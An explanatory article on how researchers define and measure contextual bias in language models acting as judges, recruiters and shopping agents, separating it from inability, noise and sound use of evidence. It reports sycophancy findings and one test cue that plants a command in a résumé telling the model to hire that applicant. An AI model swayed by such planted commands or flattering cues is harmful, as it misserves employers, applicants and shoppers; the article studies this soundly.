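# Contextual bias in language model choices: how it is defined and measured apart from reasoning ability

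## Why a wrong choice does not by itself show bias

Contextual bias is a systematic shift in a language model's choice caused by an added feature that does not change the quality of the options. This feature, called a cue, can be an endorsement, a popularity claim, a brand name or a place at the top of the list. Researchers began measuring such shifts in 2023, when developers were starting to use language models to grade other models' answers. Research has grown since then as people have let models decide more about what to buy, whom to interview and what to read. Much of this research involves ruling out other causes, because a model may choose a wrong option that has a flattering cue for reasons unrelated to the cue.

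### Choice tasks

In a choice task, a model is given a request and a list of options and picks one. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), for example, Tang, Zhang and colleagues gave models a job opening and a few résumés and asked for the best applicant. They built similar tasks from academic papers and online shop products.

The longest-studied use of language model choices is judging, in which a model reads a question and two answers and names the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and to train new ones. Shopping agents now compare prices, draw up shortlists and check out for the customer, according to The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026). Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that OpenAI has launched a ChatGPT wallet for such purchases and that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Wahba's *Black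 Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction. Models also screen job applicants, research agents select which papers to read, and coding agents choose software tools.

A model's prompt is the text it receives. In a choice task, the prompt contains the instructions, the request and the options, so it includes any cue in an applicant's file. To answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software picks one, repeating this until the answer is complete. This process is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls it. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely piece. Higher temperatures give less likely pieces more of a chance, so the same prompt may produce a different choice on the next run. A reasoning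 model is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate thought before it answers, which may or may not protect it from cues.

### One wrong pick, four explanations

Suppose an employer asks a model to pick the stronger of two applicants for a data analyst job. The criteria are a relevant degree, three years of experience, and fluency in the database language SQL. Moreau meets all three. Lind has the degree and is fluent in SQL but has only one year of experience. Lind's file includes the line "recommended by the CEO". The model picks Lind.

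Moreau is the best option by the employer's criteria, so the model was wrong to pick Lind. Lind is the target option because Lind's file contains the cue, a recommendation. Four explanations fit this choice. The model may have been unable to tell who was better. It may usually be able to tell, but have made a chance error in this run. It may have taken the recommendation as evidence about Lind, as a human recruiter might. Or the recommendation may have swayed it without good reason, and only this last case is plainly bias.

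The employer can tell the explanations apart by running the task again: 100 times with the line removed (the clean condition), 100 times with the line in place (the cued condition), and 100 times with the line plus a note that the CEO drew the name by lot. The table gives invented counts of how often the model would pick Moreau under each explanation.

| Explanation | Without the line | With the line | With the line and the note about the lottery |
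|---|---|---|---|
| Could not tell who was better | 51 | 48 | 50 |
| Slipped by chance | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| Took the line as evidence | 95 | 30 | 94 |
| Was swayed without good reason | 95 | 30 | 38 |

With the line in place, the model picks Lind in at least 14 runs in 100 under every explanation, so a single pick of Lind does not rule out any of them.

The runs without the line show how often the model errs through inability. If it finds Moreau only half the time without the line, inability explains most of its wrong choices when the line is present. In the recruitment task of Tang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the best applicant in 64.5% of cases without an endorsement, and in 44.0% when a weaker applicant's file contained an endorsement from an authority. The endorsement therefore accounts for about 20 points of the 56% error rate, and attributing all of it to bias would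 ignore the 35.5% error rate the model had without the endorsement.

Inability doesn't always produce random choices, either. A model that misreads Lind's one year as ten will pick Lind nearly every time, with or without the line. It helps to ask separately which criteria each applicant meets, because a wrong choice is weak evidence of inability too. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found an early case where a model's answer to a separate question didn't match its judgment. OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve an elementary maths problem when asked directly, but it misjudged two answers to the same problem because the answers misled it. In a small test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

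Repeating the same prompt shows how much a model's choice varies by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI judge models compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for their pair. For about three pairs in ten, the verdict was the same in every run, while for one pair no verdict reached even half of the runs. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality, which raised the average. The order of the answers was also shuffled between runs, so a preference for the first position may account for some of the variation.

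Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this decision noise but does not remove it. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining noise may come from the provider's side, for example from rounding in the arithmetic or the way servers batch requests. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) also reports that a judge's verdicts vary even with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. One run per condition is therefore a poor basis for any claim about a cue's effect. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

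It is harder to tell chance from inability than to tell either from bias. An able but noisy model still picks Moreau in most runs, while a model that cannot tell which applicant is better does not. This difference shrinks as the applicants become closer in merit. When they are equal, there is no correct choice for a majority of runs to reveal. Tang and colleagues give this as a reason to keep a real quality gap, meaning that the best option beats its rivals by a definite margin on the stated criteria.

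**Evidence or undue influence.** Suppose the employer has done all this, and the model picks Moreau 95 times without the line and 30 times with it. That rules out inability and chance, but it is harder to tell whether the model had good reason to change its choice. Endorsements can carry information, so a model that weighed the recommendation sensibly could produce the same two numbers as one that the line swayed for no good reason. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), which measured how single sentences such as "Recommended by audio experts" change AI shoppers' choices, states that influence of this kind does not by itself show an irrational bias.

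*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out to be right. Credible evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer. By that standard, picking Lind could be a reasonable mistake if the CEO's recommendations had a good record and were relevant to the job.

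The note about the lottery therefore tests what happens when the line stays but its value as evidence changes. A model that used the recommendation as evidence should go back to Moreau once it is told that the CEO drew lots, while a model under undue influence will mostly stay with Lind.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran a close relative of this test on multiple-choice questions with four options. They sampled each model's answers hundreds of times with and without a hint that named one option, and they varied the source of the hint. The measure was the change in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model picks the hinted option. Bayes' rule fixes how large the change should be. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise names one of the three wrong options at random, the log-odds should move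 by

log(3*r* / (1 − *r*)).

For a source that is right 25% of the time, this comes to log 1, or zero, because the source does no better than chance. Its hint should therefore change nothing. Below 25%, the hint should push the model away from the option. Two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the hinted option in both cases, even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 0%. When the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the log-odds should have risen by 5.89, but they rose by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. A hint from "my dog" raised the log-odds by 2 or more on average in both models, enough to lift an option from 50% to about 88%.

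This is good evidence of undue influence, at least in models of that size; Guo and colleagues could not do as many runs on large ones. Work on larger models gives more support to the view that models treat such claims as evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, by attaching false claims to questions that the models otherwise answered correctly. The models followed a claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source went up. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found a similar gradient across 11 models: wrong endorsements did more harm when the endorser was more expert. A gradient shows that the source affects the model's answers, but not whether the model gives the source the right amount of weight. The answers in Guo's experiment also had a gradient, but it started far too high and was far too shallow.

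Another way to test for undue influence is to change the wording without adding information. Buecheler and colleagues described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and an identical product with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They then raised the price of the first product until the models picked it only half the time. The premium required was one of the largest for any cue in the audit, and evidence cannot explain it because the two sentences state the same fact.

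Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, told shopping agents that the user did not trust experts' recommendations, and the effect of those recommendations nearly vanished. The agents may have weighed the recommendations sensibly, but the result does not establish this. The added sentence changed what the user wanted without changing how reliable the experts were, so an agent that simply obeyed the plainest instruction in the prompt would have behaved the same way.

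A model that never changes its answer is not ideal either. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, including cases where it was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5's apparent resistance to bias may be partly a tendency to keep its first answer, whether or not the suggestion is good.

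### From judges to agents

These distinctions took some years to emerge from work on language models as judges. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. They also found that a judge's verdict could depend on which answer came first. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%.

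Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, found that the effect of answer order depended on which models were being compared. Swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of 80 questions when it compared the chatbot Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, and on 4 of 80 when it compared Vicuna-13B with the weaker Alpaca-13B. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) compared the results of 15 models with the level that random choice would produce, an early attempt to separate bias from chance. Order effects persist in newer models. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026) gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.40% of the time on average.

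In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) widened the list to twelve biases and tested them all with the same procedure. They used an automated editor to change one thing in the judge's prompt, such as adding a fabricated book citation to the worse answer, and compared the verdicts before and after the edit. They treated a changed verdict as a sign of bias, but that inference is safe only if the judge gives the same verdict when the unedited prompt is repeated.

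Bad judgments matter more now that models act as agents, because they can lead to a purchase or a rejected applicant. Cherep and colleagues had 17 models browse a simulated web shop and put one of two products in the cart, with a cue such as "best seller" on one product or on neither. The cues shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30.7 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points for people who chose from the same pairs. Neither product was the correct answer, so the experiment could show that choices changed but not that they got worse.

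In each set of applicants that Tang and colleagues tested, one meets all three criteria and the others meet exactly two. When an endorsement favored one of the others, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 41.5%. Inability cannot explain a drop of that size, and chance alone probably cannot. The comparison still needs care, because the model's accuracy without a cue ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% across the tests of seven recruitment cues, and no cue can have caused that spread.

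## The definition: a choice that should not change

The CEO's line adds nothing to Lind's degree, years of experience or SQL skills, so an employer can reasonably expect the model to make the same choice with or without it. Tang and colleagues turned this expectation into a formal definition of contextual bias.

### The definition in symbols

Let *q* be the request and *O* the set of options. The utility *U*(*o* | *q*) is how well option *o* serves the request, and the best option is the one with the highest utility. The model is a function *f* that takes the request and the options and returns a pick, *f*(*q*, *O*). An edit *T* adds a cue to one option, the target, and leaves the others alone. The edit must keep the target's quality the same, or nearly so:

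*U*(*T*(*o*) | *q*) ≈ *U*(*o* | *q*).

If *O*′ is the set of options after the edit, the model shows contextual bias when

*f*(*q*, *O*′) ≠ *f*(*q*, *O*).

In the employer's task, the utility could be the number of criteria an applicant meets, which is three for Moreau and two for Lind. The CEO's line does not change Lind's count, so a model that picks Moreau without the line and Lind with it is biased under this definition.

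Tang and colleagues appended a fixed phrase to some options, such as a claim that a paper's code has 12,000 stars on GitHub. They had a second model rewrite others, for example to credit an ordinary product to an invented "super brand". They always put the cue on an option that was not the best, so a model that switched from the best option to that one made a worse choice.

Ye and colleagues had earlier written a version of this definition for judges. A judge's prompt *P* has three parts: an instruction, a question and the responses to compare. Editing the instruction or a response gives a new prompt *P̂*, and the judge should give the same verdict on both prompts. For instance, adding a fabricated citation to the worse answer should not change the verdict. They set a condition much like Tang's, that the edit must not change whether a response is correct. They also ask that the edit be large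 enough to expose a bias.

### Identical picks, odds or averages

"Should not change" can mean three things, which differ in strictness. Read literally, it means the model must always make the same pick on a given item. A model that samples its answers cannot do this even when the prompt is unedited. Suppose the model picks Moreau with probability 0.9 in both conditions. Two runs will agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and the other 18% will look like bias although the cue had no effect. Ye and colleagues ran six judges twice on the same unedited prompts. Where the answers were close in quality, the two verdicts agreed in only 85.6% to 92.5% of cases.

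A more workable requirement is that the model pick each option on an item with the same probability in both conditions. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to free-form answers in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, comparing prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. The answers may differ in harmless ways, such as a name or pronoun, but each conclusion, recommendation, assumption and tone should be about equally likely under both prompts.

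If the line never changes the model's pick, the odds stay the same, but the odds can also stay the same when picks do change. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves this with a counterexample that uses a hidden coin toss. In the hiring example, heads would make the model pick Moreau without the line and Lind with it, and tails would do the opposite. The line then reverses every pick, yet the odds stay at 50%. Counts from separate runs measure only the odds, so they cannot show that individual picks would have stayed the same. If the model picks Moreau 90% of the time in both conditions, the line could leave anywhere from 80% to 100% of picks unchanged.

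That proof treats a pick as the result of one particular random draw. If a pick instead means the model's most likely choice, the probabilities can change while the pick stays the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "yes" whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The model becomes three times as likely to answer something else, but a count of changed picks would not detect this.

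The weakest requirement is that the average over all items stay the same, which a model can meet even when its choices on individual items shift a great deal. The table gives invented probabilities that a model picks the better of two applicants for each of four jobs. The cue is an endorsement of the weaker applicant.

| Job | Without the cue | With the cue | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | 90% | 40% | −50 |
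| Accountant | 80% | 60% | −20 |
| Receptionist | 30% | 70% | +40 |
| Driver | 60% | 90% | +30 |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 0 |

The gains could arise if the model interpreted a CEO's interest in hiring a receptionist as a sign of favoritism. The odds moved on all four jobs, by 35 points on average if the direction is ignored, and the most likely pick changed for the analyst and the receptionist. The average that counts direction shows no effect from the cue because the gains and losses cancel out.

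Opposite shifts also cancel in real data. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of nonsense words in front of exam questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question with the strings and 20 without. On the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% without the strings, and adding them changed its average by 0.0 points. Yet accuracy on a single question moved by 4.3 points on average, up or down, after a correction for sampling noise. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 19.7 points. Mistral Large 3 lost only 3.0 points on average on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth.

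These figures may understate the movement because Zhang and colleagues averaged each question over ten different strings before measuring its change, so opposite shifts within a question also cancel out. The affected questions differed from model to model, with a mean correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so a list of affected questions for one model is little help with another.

Statisticians have long distinguished similarly between a treatment that affects nobody and one whose average effect is zero. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (2014) points out that a treatment that affects nobody must have an average effect of zero, yet tests on the same data can reject a zero average effect without rejecting the stricter claim that nobody is affected. Researchers therefore have to decide which claim to test before choosing a test.

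### Testing without an answer key

Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right choice, because it compares two outputs of the same model. Software engineers have used this idea since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that the tester states how the output should respond to a known change in the input. One such rule can check millions of automatically generated cases without labelled answers. It also works where there is no right answer, as in the shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues.

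*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that testing with known answers reveals more faults than testing without them, although labelling is expensive. A manual check of 937 broken rules found that only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from the limits of testing without known answers when the input is language.

A model can also satisfy the definition without choosing well. One that always picks the first applicant on the list will never change its pick because of a line in someone's file, but it is useless for hiring. If researchers know the best option, they can detect such a model by its poor accuracy in the clean condition.

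Knowing the best option also lets researchers tell whether a change made the choice worse. In the recruitment tests by Tang and colleagues, one cue was a command, placed in a weaker applicant's file, to ignore everyone else and hire that applicant. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 94.5% when the command was present, perhaps because the model penalized the applicant for it. The size of this gain is uncertain because the model's accuracy without cues was uneven. The changed picks still count as bias under the definition, and without an answer key researchers could not distinguish them from changes for the worse.

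### Cues on an option and changes around it

Tang's edit always acts on an option. Ye and colleagues also allowed edits to the instruction, such as a statement that 90% of people prefer the first answer. That statement is outside the answers but still favors one of them, so it works like a cue on an option. Other changes, such as the made-up words in Zhang's experiment, favor none of the options.

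When a cue is attached to one option, researchers can test a specific prediction, usually that the model will choose that option more often. A change in the surrounding text has no target, so it may move the model towards an option on one item and away from it on the next. Averages are then especially likely to hide the effect, because these shifts can cancel out.

Surrounding text can also change the task itself. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models chose between the same options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. Comparing every pair of settings for each model and question gave 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, where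 chance alone would produce about 5%. Changing the setting had a far larger effect than paraphrasing the prompt.

Some of these shifts may not break the definition. Writing a Reddit post about vibes is a different task from writing a news article about them, so the request *q* has arguably changed. That argument doesn't apply to life expectancy, which is the same for every reader. Choices still differed in 31% of comparisons on the two factual questions, compared with 40% on the four questions of taste.

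### A pronoun for someone else

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and added one sentence before it. They used 360 short sentences about two people, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The model had to fill the blank with a masculine or feminine pronoun. Nothing in the sentence reveals the mechanic's gender, so an unbiased model should choose each pronoun half the time.

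In two of the five conditions, the added sentence contained a pronoun for the other person, saying for example that the mechanic had called about *her* car or *his* car, meaning the customer's. Two others added unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue", and one added nothing. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition at least 200 times on five models with 7.6 to 22 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They listed the masculine pronoun first in half the runs and the feminine first in the rest.

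The customer's pronoun gives no information about the mechanic's gender, but it shifted all five models' choices towards the pronoun's gender, and feminine pronouns had the larger effect. The unrelated sentences shifted the choices less in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Without an added sentence, four models' choices followed common stereotypes about which roles are feminine. With the customer's pronoun present, the link to stereotypes was significant only in Llama, and only after a masculine pronoun. In most models, the pronoun was then the best predictor of the answer.

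This may happen partly because the models misidentify whom the blank refers to. If a model takes the blank to refer to the customer, repeating the customer's pronoun is reasonable. Kumar and colleagues also asked the models which of the two people the blank referred to. The share of correct answers ranged from 45% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 74% for Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B, where guessing would give 50%.

The added sentence may simply make one pronoun more common overall. To check for any effect beyond this direct one, Kumar and colleagues used a test from *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala, 2015), which had applied it to polls that varied the order of two questions.

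The test uses a pair of sentences, one with a pronoun for the mechanic and one with a pronoun for the customer. In the first order, the researchers fill in the customer's pronoun and the model chooses the mechanic's. In the second, they fill in the mechanic's and the model chooses the customer's. If each pronoun had a fixed value regardless of order, the two would match equally often in both orders. If the match rates differ, at least one pronoun did not have such a value. The test then subtracts the part of the difference that the overall change in each pronoun could explain, and examines the remainder.

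Score a feminine pronoun as +1 and a masculine one as −1. Let *M* be the share of runs in which the pronouns match minus the share in which they differ, and let *a* and *b* be the average scores of the mechanic's and the customer's pronouns. With subscripts for the two orders, the remainder is

Δ*C* = |*M*₁ − *M*₂| − (|*a*₁ − *a*₂| + |*b*₁ − *b*₂|).

Suppose the researchers fill in a feminine pronoun half the time, which gives an average score of 0. In the first order, the model's choice matches the customer's pronoun in 90% of runs and is feminine in 55%, so *M*₁ = 0.8, *a*₁ = 0.1 and *b*₁ = 0. In the second order, the choice matches in 50% of runs and is feminine in 60%, so *M*₂ = 0, *a*₂ = 0 and *b*₂ = 0.2. The remainder is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Any remainder above zero counts as dependence not explained by the separate shifts.

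Kumar and colleagues found such a remainder in 19% of the 180 sentence pairs for Qwen, 22% for Llama, 27% for GPT-OSS 20B, 39% for Gemma and 52% for Phi-4. They conclude that in these cases the model forms a new bias in each context, rather than having a stable one that the context shifts.

The formula supports a narrower conclusion. A model that repeats the given pronoun equally often in both sentences cannot score above zero, so the result rules out uniform repetition. But the model in the worked example scores 0.5 merely by copying the pronoun in one sentence and ignoring it in the other. Sampling error can also push a pair's score above zero, and a pair counted if its score was above zero with the two pronouns listed in either order. For GPT-OSS, more than a quarter of pairs scored above zero when the masculine pronoun came first, and only 3% when the feminine did. The appendix also appears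 to contain an error. It gives the product of two separate probabilities where Dzhafarov and colleagues use the joint probability that both pronouns are feminine, and the test makes sense only with the joint probability.

People's answers also depend on context. In 73 pairs of poll questions, Dzhafarov and colleagues found that question order often changed the answers, but they found no convincing context effect beyond the separate shifts in the answers to each question. Kumar and colleagues used a different task and did not test people on it.

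### What counts as quality, and who decides

The definition works only if someone first specifies the utility *U*. Tang and colleagues based it on reviewers' ratings for papers, the number of the shopper's requirements met for products, and three hiring criteria for applicants. An employer who trusts the CEO's judgment of talent would use a different *U*, under which the line in Lind's file would raise Lind's utility.

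Fixed criteria do not remove the difficulty. One recruitment cue adds a degree from MIT and a leading role at Google to a weaker applicant's résumé, and the hiring criteria include academic background and relevant experience. A model that switches to this applicant may be applying the criteria to the changed résumé. If so, the condition that quality stays the same is not met.

An edit that changes the feature also changes the wording. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into sentences and found that models wrongly classed sentences about White people as negative unusually often. American texts seldom state that a person is White, so the researchers suspect that the models reacted to the odd phrasing rather than to the group.

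Whether a feature *should* matter is partly a question of values. Yang and colleagues say that their tests measure how sensitive a model is to a feature, and leave open whether the model should use it. Demir and colleagues had to decide this for about 2,500 pairs of prompts. With domain experts, they wrote a policy that gives each pair one of three labels: the answer should stay the same, the answer should differ, or either is acceptable. They acknowledge that these labels rest on contestable norms, and plan to release the pairs without the scoring rubrics to avoid presenting their own judgments as ground truth.

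## Whether the added feature is really irrelevant

The definition from Tang and colleagues works only if the cue leaves the target's quality unchanged, and many cues do not clearly meet that condition. Good products tend to sell well, and experts tend to recommend good work in their field, so sales and recommendations are some evidence of quality. Free shipping is not, but it saves the buyer money. Anyone who calls a response to such features a bias has to explain why the model should have ignored them.

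### A standard from forensic science

Forensic scientists have the same problem and also call it contextual bias. Suppose a fingerprint examiner is comparing a crime-scene print with a suspect's prints and hears that the suspect has confessed. The confession makes it more likely that the print is the suspect's, though it reveals nothing about the print's ridges. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a statement of views from a US Justice Department advisory body, holds that the examiner should still disregard the confession. Information is task-relevant only if the examiner needs it to draw conclusions about the question asked, from the physical evidence under examination, by an accepted method.

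An appendix defines this formally. Let *P* be the proposition that the suspect left the print, *NP* the proposition that someone else did, and *E* the features of the prints. Information is task-relevant if it can help the examiner judge *p*(*E* | *P*) or *p*(*E* | *NP*), the probability of seeing those features under each proposition. The surface that held the print is relevant because a curved surface can distort a print and explain a mismatch. A confession or an alibi is not relevant, because it changes the probability of *P* but not *p*(*E* | *P*) or *p*(*E* | *NP*).

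A cue can be informative and still irrelevant to the task. In the employer's task, the evidence to examine is each applicant's degree, experience and SQL. A note that Lind's "one year" counts only full-time work would be relevant, because it affects how to read that evidence. The CEO's line doesn't affect how to read it, so the line is irrelevant even if the CEO is an excellent judge of talent.

The argument for such a strict rule is that examiners and the people who use their reports have different jobs. Police, prosecutors and jurors will weigh the confession themselves, and if it has already influenced the fingerprint report, they will count it twice. The Commission cites experiments in which outside information did influence examiners, who reported fewer matches after hearing that the suspect had a solid alibi. A model that scores résumés for a hiring panel is in much the same position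 as the examiner. A shopping agent told only to buy a good kettle is in a different position, because nobody has limited the evidence it may use and nobody will weigh the reviews afterwards.

The table sorts some of the cues that Tang and colleagues used under both kinds of request.

| Cue | The request fixes the criteria | The request is for the best option overall |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the list | Irrelevant | Irrelevant if the order is random, evidence if someone ranked the list by quality |
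| Unrelated remark, such as an author's pledge to save polar bears | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Popularity, such as 10,000 sales last month | Irrelevant | Evidence, if buyers could judge the product |
| Authority, such as a CEO's recommendation | Irrelevant | Evidence, if the source is reliable and knows the option |
| Price offer, such as 90% off | Relevant if price is a criterion | A real benefit, if the final price is lower |
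| Famous university or employer | Relevant if education or experience is a criterion | Evidence |

Bias is clearest when list position or an unrelated remark changes a model's choice. The price offer is the hardest case to judge. Tang and colleagues class a 90% discount as a marketing bias because it meets none of the shopper's stated requirements, but most real shoppers would care about it.

Their cues are also invented, but nothing in the prompt indicates this, so a fair standard has to be based on how much evidence the cue provided, given the prompt.

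### How large a shift is warranted

Suppose an endorsement appears on 60% of good products and 30% of poor ones, and a shopper starts with even odds that a certain product is good. By Bayes' rule, the shopper should multiply the odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

odds after = odds before × (0.60 / 0.30).

The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A model that raised its estimate from 50% to 67% would be using the endorsement correctly. Bias is any shift beyond that. On the log-odds scale, the warranted shift is log 2, or 0.69. A model that went from 50% to 90% would shift by 2.20, which is 1.50 more than warranted.

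This rule applies to estimates, and choices do not change in proportion to them. Suppose the stated criteria put the odds at 9 to 1 that Moreau is the better hire, and Lind's endorsement halves those odds to 9 to 2. Moreau is still the right pick. So when one option is clearly better, a modest endorsement should change very few choices. But if two options are otherwise equal, as in the shopping experiments with matched products, even weak evidence is a reason to choose the endorsed one every time. A shift from 50% to 100% could be rational there, so a large shift does not show that a model gave the cue too much weight.

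The 60% and 30% are invented, and real figures are hard to come by. Guo and colleagues got around this by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, took the figures from the model itself. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They ask a model how likely an outcome *X* is, how likely some evidence *E* would be if *X* were true, and how likely *E* would be if *X* were false. From the three answers they compute the probability that the model ought to give *X* once it learns *E*:

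*P*\*(*X* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *X*) *P*(*X*) / [*P*(*E* | *X*) *P*(*X*) + *P*(*E* | not *X*) (1 − *P*(*X*))].

A model that gives 50%, 60% and 30% should then give 67%. Its Bayesian error is the gap between 67% and the figure it actually gives.

To see what opinions add, they ask for the final probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named stranger predicting *X*, and with the user predicting *X*. They measure sycophancy as the difference between the probabilities in the stranger and user versions. The tasks are forecasting how a conversation will end, judging whether an act is moral, and judging whether it is acceptable in a given country.

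For some models, comparing the user's opinion with a stranger's changes how the shift should be interpreted. The user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's log-odds by 0.398, but a stranger's opinion raised them by 0.323, so only 0.075 of the shift came from the opinion being the user's. With only a before-and-after test, the whole shift would have looked like flattery. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stranger's opinion lowered the log-odds by 0.079, and switching to the user's opinion raised them by 0.624.

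Before the user gave an opinion, the six models in the main comparison already had large Bayesian errors, with typical gaps of 20 to 45 percentage points. The opinion changed the typical gap by between −3 and +6 points. Atwell and colleagues also report that the error grew when a model's figure was already too high and the opinion pushed it higher, but this is true by arithmetic and tells us little. The opposite case is a more useful warning, because when a model updates too little, pressure from the user can push it closer to the right figure and make its bias look like better reasoning.

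This standard tests only whether a model's figures are consistent with one another. A model that estimated that endorsements appear on 99% of good products and 1% of poor ones could change its judgment drastically in response to every endorsement and still pass. *P*\* also leaves out the opinion, so if the opinion is informative, some of the measured error is sensible updating.

### Badges in a mock shop

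Shopping agents respond differently to different labels. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached badges at random. They gave the agent an open-ended request to find a good product for a typical person. They fitted a statistical model in which each feature multiplies the odds that the agent picks a product.

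The table shows what each badge would do to a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Agent | "Sponsored" | "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

A warning that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to choose the product. The agents' response therefore depended on what the label said. They discounted paid promotion and favored products that the shop itself seemed to recommend, as a careful human might. The badges were uninformative because they were assigned at random, but the agents could not tell this from the page.

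The size of the response is harder to defend. The "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds of a product being chosen by about 2.2 for GPT-4.1 and 6.7 for Gemini. Some of that difference could reflect how noisy each agent's choices are, but it remains when the effect is converted to a price. The badge offset a 65% higher price for GPT-4.1 and a 138% higher price for Gemini. The same badge on the same page can't be worth both amounts to the same typical shopper.

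Position looks much more like plain bias. The fitted estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product 4.5% of the time when it is in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it is in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favored the first column and Gemini favored the two on the right, a disagreement that would be odd if position were a sign of quality. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Allouah and colleagues also told them to prioritize price, the premium for "Overall Pick" shrank substantially, but position effects remained.

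### Whose answers a model adopts

A source's identity affects models' answers even when that source is no more accurate than others. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the unanimous answer of one to nine friends, experts or other language models. The answer was right half the time, whoever gave it.

When nine experts were wrong, the tested models gave the experts' answer on 36.5% of reading-comprehension questions, compared with 16.0% when the wrong answer came from nine language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models. The 16.0% overstates that influence because, with only two possible answers, a model that errs by itself also matches a wrong source, and the tested models erred on 10% to 12% of the questions when they saw no one else's answer.

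Deference to the experts was not necessarily a bias, because the models had no information that the experts were right only half the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97 on average. Bayes' rule would give that shift for nine independent experts who are each right about 71% of the time, a modest accuracy to assume for experts on a reading test. For nine friends, the shift of 2.31 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%. Real experts often share their mistakes, so the right shift would be smaller than for independent ones, but the experiment does not establish that the models' shifts were too large.

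A test of social influence should also count the times when the influence helps. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models answer a question, showed them the answers of six simulated peers, and asked again. A harmful revision turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a beneficial revision does the reverse. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

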